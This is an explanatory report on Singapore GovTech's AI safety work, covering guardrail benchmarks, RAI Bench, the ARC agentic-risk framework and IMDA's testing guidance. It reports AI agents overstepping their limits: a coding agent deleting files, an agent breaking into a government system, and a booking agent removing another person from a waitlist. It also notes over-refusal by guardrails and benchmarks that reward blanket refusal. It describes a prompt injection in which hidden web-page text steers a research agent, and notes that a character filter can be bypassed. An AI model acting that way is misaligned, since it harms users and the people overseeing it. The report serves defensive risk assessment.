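Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and gpt-oss-safeguard, from OpenAI, scored well ahead of Google's filter, which came third with an average of 69.5. Developers can download both of the top two models. The gap between them is too small to matter. Chua and colleagues report margins of error of about a tenth of a point for each score, but with 1,341 texts a couple of points either way is more realistic.

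The test set-up somewhat favoured both leading filters. gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever written policy a developer gives it, and the team gave it RabakBench's own definitions of harm. Qwen3Guard has a middle verdict, "controversial", which the team counted as unsafe. That raises recall, and any extra false positives do little to lower the score on RabakBench, where a filter that flagged everything would score higher than any of the 13 averages.

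WildGuard's F1 fell from 86.1 on English benchmarks to an average of 47.3 on RabakBench, which Chua and colleagues cite as evidence that filters fail on local language. Most of that fall comes from Malay and Tamil. WildGuard still scored 78.9 on Singlish, so its main problem seems to be unfamiliar languages rather than Singaporean slang. DuoGuard, a small open filter, is better evidence for their argument because its F1 fell from 74.9 to 42.3 on Singlish.

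LionGuard 2 is missing from the revised comparison. Its four scores in the paper by Tan and colleagues average about 80.2, two points below Qwen3Guard. That gap means little, because scores differ between the two papers even for the same filter. Azure's Chinese score, for example, is 67.0 in one and 73.6 in the other.

On these figures, the local filter LionGuard 2 still has an edge in Singlish, where it scores 88.1, about six points above the best general filter. It is roughly level with gpt-oss-safeguard in Chinese, and trails Qwen3Guard by about six points in Malay and 17 in Tamil.

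Even LionGuard 2's lead on Singlish may be partly an artefact of its overlap with RabakBench. The two share labelling LLMs and definitions of harm, and both use local forums. A classifier that has learned to label as those LLMs do will probably match their labels on new forum texts, including the wrong ones. Nobody has measured how many points this adds to LionGuard 2's score. LionGuard 2 still has the advantage of needing much less computing power.

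### Tests from outside GovTech

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) object in *SEA-SafeguardBench* that RabakBench's prompts come from forums and so mostly show people talking to each other, not to an LLM. The complaint is reasonable, because people insult strangers on a forum but ask a chatbot to do things, and a dangerous request can be polite. The rewritten queries only partly answer it, since they make up well under half of the texts and a forum insult rephrased as a request may still differ from what users ask for.

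Tasawong and colleagues, several of whom work at AI Singapore, built a benchmark of 21,640 prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. One part contains existing English safety tests and human-corrected translations of them. For another, native speakers wrote safe and unsafe prompts about local culture. A third contains requests for content about local taboos, such as a blog post telling people in Myanmar that it is acceptable to criticise Buddhism.

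In a rare evaluation from outside GovTech, researchers tested LionGuard 2 and found an average PR-AUC of 0.702 on prompts and 0.564 on LLM responses, compared with 0.795 and 0.816 for Qwen3Guard. Its score on responses was the lowest of any system they tested. LionGuard 2 was at a disadvantage because the benchmark includes Thai, Burmese, Vietnamese and other languages that GovTech never designed it for, and leaves out Singlish and Chinese. Still, it also trailed Qwen3Guard in English, scoring 0.856 on the general prompts compared with 0.941.

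The false alarms are more worrying. LionGuard 2 flagged 46% of the safe English prompts in the general part, while LlamaGuard 3 flagged 12% and OpenAI's filter 5%. Ordinary users would see fewer false alarms, because some of these prompts resemble dangerous ones. But the result supports the suspicion that flagging too much accounts for some of LionGuard 2's high F1 scores.

It did much better on prompts about Singapore that native speakers had written in English, flagging only 5% of the safe ones. Its F1 was 88.6, against 76.1 for LlamaGuard 3 and 66.2 for OpenAI's filter. Part of that lead comes from the threshold each filter uses. On PR-AUC, which covers every threshold, OpenAI's filter was slightly ahead, at 0.977 to 0.967. A developer who lowered OpenAI's threshold could probably get similar results on these prompts, though perhaps not on Singlish.

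The same group has since made a competing filter, *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui et al., 2026). The group used LLMs to write and label about 870,000 training examples per language on topics such as food, festivals and politics. Native speakers checked a sample and judged 8% of it both poorly written and poorly labelled. The largest version of the filter had a PR-AUC of 0.795 on prompts and 0.752 on responses in a Southeast Asian cultural test. It covers English, Malay and Tamil but not Chinese. Since the group also built SEA-SafeguardBench, its filter may have an advantage on that benchmark, as LionGuard 2 does on RabakBench.

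### RAI Bench

Agencies have to choose an LLM for their applications as well as a filter. GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench*, or RAI Bench, compares LLMs on safety, robustness and fairness in tasks that resemble government use. The August 2026 run covered 79 models, and the site also includes evaluations of eight guardrails.

To test safety, GovTech gives each model 50 adversarial prompts from RabakBench in four settings: a general chatbot, a physics tutor, a career adviser and a writer of job descriptions. The career adviser, for example, gets requests for job scams aimed at Singaporean workers, and the job-description writer gets requests that break local guidelines on fair employment. Another LLM judges the answers. Refusals and safe redirections both count as successes, and the average success rate across models was 87%. GovTech has also released MinorBench, a set of 299 prompts that tests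 whether LLMs refuse requests unsuitable for children.

The robustness test covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application finds passages in a set of documents and gives them to the LLM with the question. GovTech has 331 questions and answers from four government policy documents. It removes the answer to a question, instructs the model to cite a source or reply that it doesn't know, and checks whether the model makes up an answer. According to GovTech's *Responsible AI Benchmark*, an earlier version of the site, the method comes from KnowOrNot, a framework for testing whether LLMs identify questions that their documents can't answer.

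The average RAG score was 58%, a poor result for anyone building a benefits chatbot, even though an explicit instruction to say "I don't know" made the test easier. The other 42% of answers were not necessarily invented, because a second judging step grades the accuracy of any answer a model gives.

To test fairness, GovTech has models write testimonials for 3,520 invented students, changing only the names to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. It measures the tone and formality of each testimonial and counts adjectives that fit stereotypes, such as those about leadership or sociability. The disparity score is the largest statistically significant effect of gender or ethnicity, so lower is better. The average was 0.275, which is hard to interpret on its own because the score is mainly useful for ranking models.

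By June 2026, GovTech had tested 68 models, and the averages had barely changed, at 88%, 58% and 0.276. Newer models don't always refuse more harmful prompts. Qwen3.7 Max refused 85% of them, while the older Qwen3 235B Thinking refused 95%.

Small differences in refusal scores deserve little weight. Even with 200 answers per model, a score of 87% has a margin of error of about five points, and only four points separate GovTech's top third from its bottom third. The safety and RAG tests also don't penalise excessive caution. A model that refused every request would get a perfect safety score, and one that always claimed not to know would do very well on RAG.

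The best model often differs across the three scores. One model refused 89% of the harmful prompts but scored only 24% on RAG, and another refused 90% but had the worst disparity score, 0.92. An agency building a chatbot to explain policy should probably give more weight to the RAG score than to a slightly higher refusal rate, because Sentinel can block some abuse but GovTech's documentation lists no working guardrail against invented answers.

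## AI agents and national guidance, 2025 to 2026

Agentic AI systems plan and take actions, such as running code or searching the web, with little human input at each step. Like a chatbot, an agentic system can mislead a citizen with an invented answer, but it can also act on that answer. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework, GovTech's method for managing these risks.

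Lee works at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The three wrote ARC for a central team that oversees many agentic systems in one organisation. They consider it unsustainable in the long run for such a team to study every system in depth. Under ARC, the team keeps one register of risks and controls, and developers select the entries that apply to their own system.

### Why ARC goes by capability

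In ARC, a capability is something the system can do on its own with its tools and resources, such as searching the internet or deleting files. ARC classifies systems by capability rather than by tool because tools are a poor guide to risk. Competing web search products all expose an agent to the same malicious pages. A single connector to GitHub, the code-hosting site, lets an agent both read proposed changes to a program and make changes itself. New tools also appear so often that a rule for each would soon be out of date.

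Khoo and colleagues give two more reasons. An organisation can be less strict with systems that have few capabilities, and people without technical training can understand a phrase like "can make payments". The second matters because the official who knows how much harm a wrong payment would do is often not an engineer.

Capabilities are one of three sources of risk in the framework:

| Source | What it covers | Example of a risk |
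| --- | --- | --- |
| Components | The LLM, its instructions, its tools and its memory | An attacker plants false information in the memory |
| Design | How agents work together, what each may access, and how people monitor them | One agent's mistake spreads to the others |
| Capabilities | Thirteen kinds of action | The agent deletes a database |

The thirteen capabilities fall into three groups. The cognitive capabilities are planning, delegating to other agents and choosing tools. The interaction capabilities are conversation, images and sound, official communications, business transactions, internet search, operating a computer through its screen and mouse, and using other software interfaces. The operational capabilities are running code, managing files and data, and changing system settings. Every agentic system has components and a design, so the risks from these apply to all systems,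 while the capability risks depend on which capabilities a system has.

For each source, the team asks how it could fail. The agent might perform badly, an outsider might manipulate it, or a tool or resource might malfunction. The team then asks what harm would follow, using nine categories of hazard, including data breaches, hateful content and misinformation. If an agent overwhelms a database with repeated queries, for example, the source is its capability to manage data, the failure is the agent's, and the hazard is a disrupted service.

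Some combinations make no sense, so Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that academic research or real cases support. This keeps the register short, but it excludes new kinds of failure until someone has seen or studied them.

Each risk in the register comes with controls at one of three levels:

- Level 0 controls are compulsory as written. One is to log everything that enters and leaves the LLM and review the logs regularly.
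- Level 1 controls leave developers room to adapt them. One is to require human approval before high-impact actions.
- Level 2 controls are recommendations for high-risk systems. One is to read the LLM's system card, its maker's account of how the model behaves, before choosing it.

### A research agent and a coding agent

Khoo and colleagues work through two hypothetical systems. The first, Researcher, takes a question from a user, plans its research, searches the web and writes a report. Its three capabilities are planning, conversation and internet search. The risks from these capabilities, together with the component and design risks, bring the number of applicable risks to 38.

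The team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. In this example a risk counts as relevant only if it scores at least 3 for impact and at least 4 for likelihood. Ten risks pass, and the register links them to 17 controls that the developers must adopt or adapt. Some of the scores are:

| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Relevant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious web pages redirect the agent | 4 | 5 | Yes |
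| The agent invents facts | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| The agent writes controversial content | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| The agent's plan doesn't meet the user's needs | 3 | 2 | No |
| The LLM comes from an untrustworthy source | 3 | 1 | No |
| The agent repeats personal information | 2 | 3 | No |

If a user asks Researcher about home loans, one of the pages it finds might contain hidden text telling AI systems to recommend a particular lender. The LLM receives the user's request and the page's text as one input, so it may follow the hidden instruction. Khoo and colleagues give this attack, called prompt injection, an impact of 4 because the damage can spread beyond the system and hurt the organisation's reputation. They give it a likelihood of 5 because people have demonstrated it in real cases and attackers need no access to the system.

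Both scores pass, so developers have to respond, and Khoo and colleagues suggest three controls. A guardrail can screen incoming text for injected instructions. A filter can neutralise special characters and formatting before a page's text reaches the LLM. Developers can also use a search service that returns results in fixed fields, so the agent doesn't have to scrape whole pages. Sentinel offers PromptGuard to detect injections, but developers would have to run it on web pages as well as user messages.

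An attacker can still get past a filter for special characters by writing the instruction in ordinary prose. Khoo and colleagues also acknowledge that guardrails trained on past attacks may miss new ones.

The second system, Vibe Coder, lets people with no technical training describe a web application in ordinary language. It then writes the code, runs it and puts the result on a staging site for testing. It has seven capabilities and 48 applicable risks, of which 25 are relevant. One relevant risk is that the agent deletes files or database tables. This risk scores 3 for impact, because the application never goes into live use, and 4 for likelihood, because a coding agent from Replit has done it.

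The extra capabilities explain only part of the difference between 10 relevant risks and 25, because Khoo and colleagues also gave Vibe Coder's company a lower likelihood threshold, 3 instead of 4, to represent a more cautious organisation. They don't report how many of the 25 risks would have been relevant at a threshold of 4, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the company's caution.

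The totals also don't match the register at the end of the paper. That register has 46 risks, fewer than the 48 that supposedly apply to Vibe Coder alone. The full assessment of Researcher has 28 entries instead of 38, with nine relevant instead of ten. The main text cites risk numbers as high as 54, so its totals probably come from an earlier, longer register. This doesn't affect the method, but a developer trying to learn it by reproducing the example would get different numbers.

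### Weaknesses in the method

Requiring a risk to pass both thresholds can exclude one that is catastrophic but unlikely. This is an inference from Khoo and colleagues' rule, and they don't discuss it. Under Researcher's thresholds, a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 would be excluded. Multiplying the scores, a common way to rank risks, would put it at 15, above controversial content, which is kept with a 12. The problem doesn't arise in the example because none of Researcher's risks combines a very high impact with a low likelihood. It could easily arise in government, where an agent that can edit benefit records might rarely go wrong, but one bad error could stop payments to thousands of people.

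In ARC, Khoo and colleagues partly address this problem by telling organisations to assess residual risk, the risk that remains after developers have added controls, and to take further measures if that risk is unacceptable. A careful team might catch a dropped risk at that point, but neither worked example reaches this step, and a team that has already dropped a risk has little reason to look at it again. It would be safer to keep every risk with an impact of 5, whatever its likelihood.

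Some of the low likelihood scores also depend on existing precautions. Researcher scores 1 for the likelihood of a compromised LLM because it uses models from trusted suppliers. That risk is then dropped, even though its first control in the register is to use only such models. The remaining required controls might not prevent a later developer from switching to an unvetted model. Khoo and colleagues presumably want such precautions to stay, since they describe the component and design risks as a baseline for all systems, but they apply the thresholds to those risks too.

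The scoring is also subjective. Khoo and colleagues rate the likelihood of file deletion 4 out of 5, though they call it "relatively rare and not easily reproduced". Another team might reasonably give it a 2, which would remove the risk from Vibe Coder's list.

Risks that arise from a combination of capabilities are even harder to address. A malicious page can cause Researcher to write a bad report, but the same page could cause an agent that also manages files to delete them. The register lists risks for each capability separately, and Khoo and colleagues leave combinations to the assessment of residual risk.

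The ARC paper acknowledges that the framework has not been evaluated empirically and leaves validation of the risks and controls to later work. ARC is a sensible checklist, but nobody has yet shown that agents built with it fail less often.

### GovTech's links with the national bodies

GovTech's clearest contribution to national guidance is its work on IMDA's Starter Kit for testing LLM applications. In the introduction to version 1.0 (January 2026), IMDA says it worked closely with AI experts from GovTech and CSA. IMDA also drew on a testing pilot with over 30 companies and on feedback from more than 60. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*, GovTech and CSA had developed and run AI tests for government agencies, and the testing guidance incorporates their input. IMDA doesn't specify in the introduction which parts came from GovTech.

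A developer who follows the Starter Kit first decides which of its five risks matter and sets a pass mark for each. IMDA doesn't set a universal pass mark because a medical diagnosis application needs to be more accurate than one that answers general customer enquiries. The developer then tests the whole application and, if the results are poor, tests parts such as the filters and the system prompt to find the cause. For undesirable content, IMDA also wants developers to check whether the application refuses too much, which RAI Bench's safety test doesn't check.

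IMDA suggests GovTech's RabakBench, or the hate speech set SGHateCheck, for testing for content that is harmful in Singapore's context. The recommendation may be temporary, since it applies only while IMDA develops its own benchmark.

GovTech staff have also spoken at the AI Verify Foundation. The foundation's *Beyond the Hype* describes an August meetup for more than 90 practitioners, where Benjamin Goh presented AI Guardian, and Jessica Foo and Shaun Khoo presented KnowOrNot, the framework behind RAI Bench's RAG test. Such events may have some influence on policy, though much less directly than helping to write the guidance. According to the foundation's *Testing Agentic AI Systems in the Real World*, Wan Sie Lee of IMDA called industry exchanges of this kind critical inputs into policy work such as the Starter Kit.

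ARC is linked to national policy mostly through citations. IMDA published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026, and Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, describe it as apparently the only formal framework that explicitly addresses agentic AI. IMDA adapted the framework's diagram of an agent's components from ARC and two other sources, and refers readers to ARC and CSA's draft guidance for a fuller list of technical controls. IMDA worked with "government agencies" on the framework but doesn't name GovTech as one of them.

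Like ARC, IMDA's framework treats risk as a combination of impact and likelihood, and considers what an agent can do. It distinguishes the range of actions an agent is permitted to take from its autonomy, meaning how far it decides for itself when and how to act. An agent that can only read a database is less dangerous than one that can write to it, and an agent that follows a fixed procedure is more predictable than one that makes its own plan. IMDA also considers whether anyone can undo an action, which ARC's scoring doesn't treat as a separate factor. For example, a scheduled meeting is easy to cancel, but an email sent to an outside party can't be recalled.

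IMDA gives more attention than ARC to the people who work with the agent. It advises organisations to require human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and then to audit whether the approvals work, because people tend to trust a system that has usually been right. ARC lists human approval as a control for many risks but has little guidance on officials who handle many requests a day and begin approving them without reading them.

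IMDA and GovTech differ on threat modelling, in which a team works out step by step how an attacker could break into a system. IMDA recommends it and refers readers to CSA for instructions. Khoo and colleagues consider it too complex for many developers, especially those without cybersecurity training, and offer ARC partly as an easier alternative. An agency could reasonably use ARC for every agent and reserve threat modelling for the few that handle money or sensitive data.

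IMDA's framework is voluntary. According to AI Verify Foundation, a May 2026 update added case studies of organisations applying it. That same month, MP Sylvia Lim asked what would lead the government to turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. In its reply, MDDI (2026) described the framework as guidance for organisations.

GovTech and the AI Safety Institute appear to have no joint project on the public record. Both have helped with IMDA's testing guidance, but GovTech's documented contribution is to the kit for LLM applications and the institute's is to a newer kit for agents.

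### Agent trials and the October 2026 initiatives

MDDI told Parliament in a reply dated 14 October 2025 that GovTech had also been experimenting with AI agents in public-sector uses, according to the Workers' Party's *Written answers to WP's oral questions and written questions* (2025).

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government system. OpenAI discovered the breach in August but didn't alert the Australian authorities until weeks later. Questioned in Parliament on 7 October, Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How said that Singapore was running trials and reviewing its rules (AsiaOne, *Cannot wait for others to tell us*, 2026). His sentence about the review was almost word for word the one MDDI had used in 2025. The article doesn't mention GovTech or give any results from the trials, so it is hard to tell what the government has learned from a year of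 experiments.

GovTech is building a registry of who owns each AI agent and what the agent does, as the government prepares to offer agents to about 150,000 public officers, according to GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents*. This fits IMDA's advice to give each agent its own identity and tie it to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The registry can show who is responsible after an agent does damage, but it won't prevent the damage.

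On 14 October 2026 IMDA launched a second starter kit, for testing AI agents. It has four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and activity logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. The main change from testing chatbots is that testers examine the agent's actions as well as its final result. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent asked to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist, which a test that checked only for a successful booking could have missed.

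IMDA consulted government agencies, the AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. GovTech may be among the agencies, but neither Chee nor AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) names it.

The same day, IMDA announced the first five companies accredited under the AI Verify Foundation's scheme for outside testers: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Companies in an earlier pilot had asked for such a scheme, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025). Accreditation lasts a year and covers specific kinds of testing, so a firm qualified to test chatbots isn't necessarily qualified to test agents. Neither news report mentions a role for GovTech in the scheme. It serves businesses looking for an outside tester, while public agencies can already test their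 applications with GovTech's Litmus.
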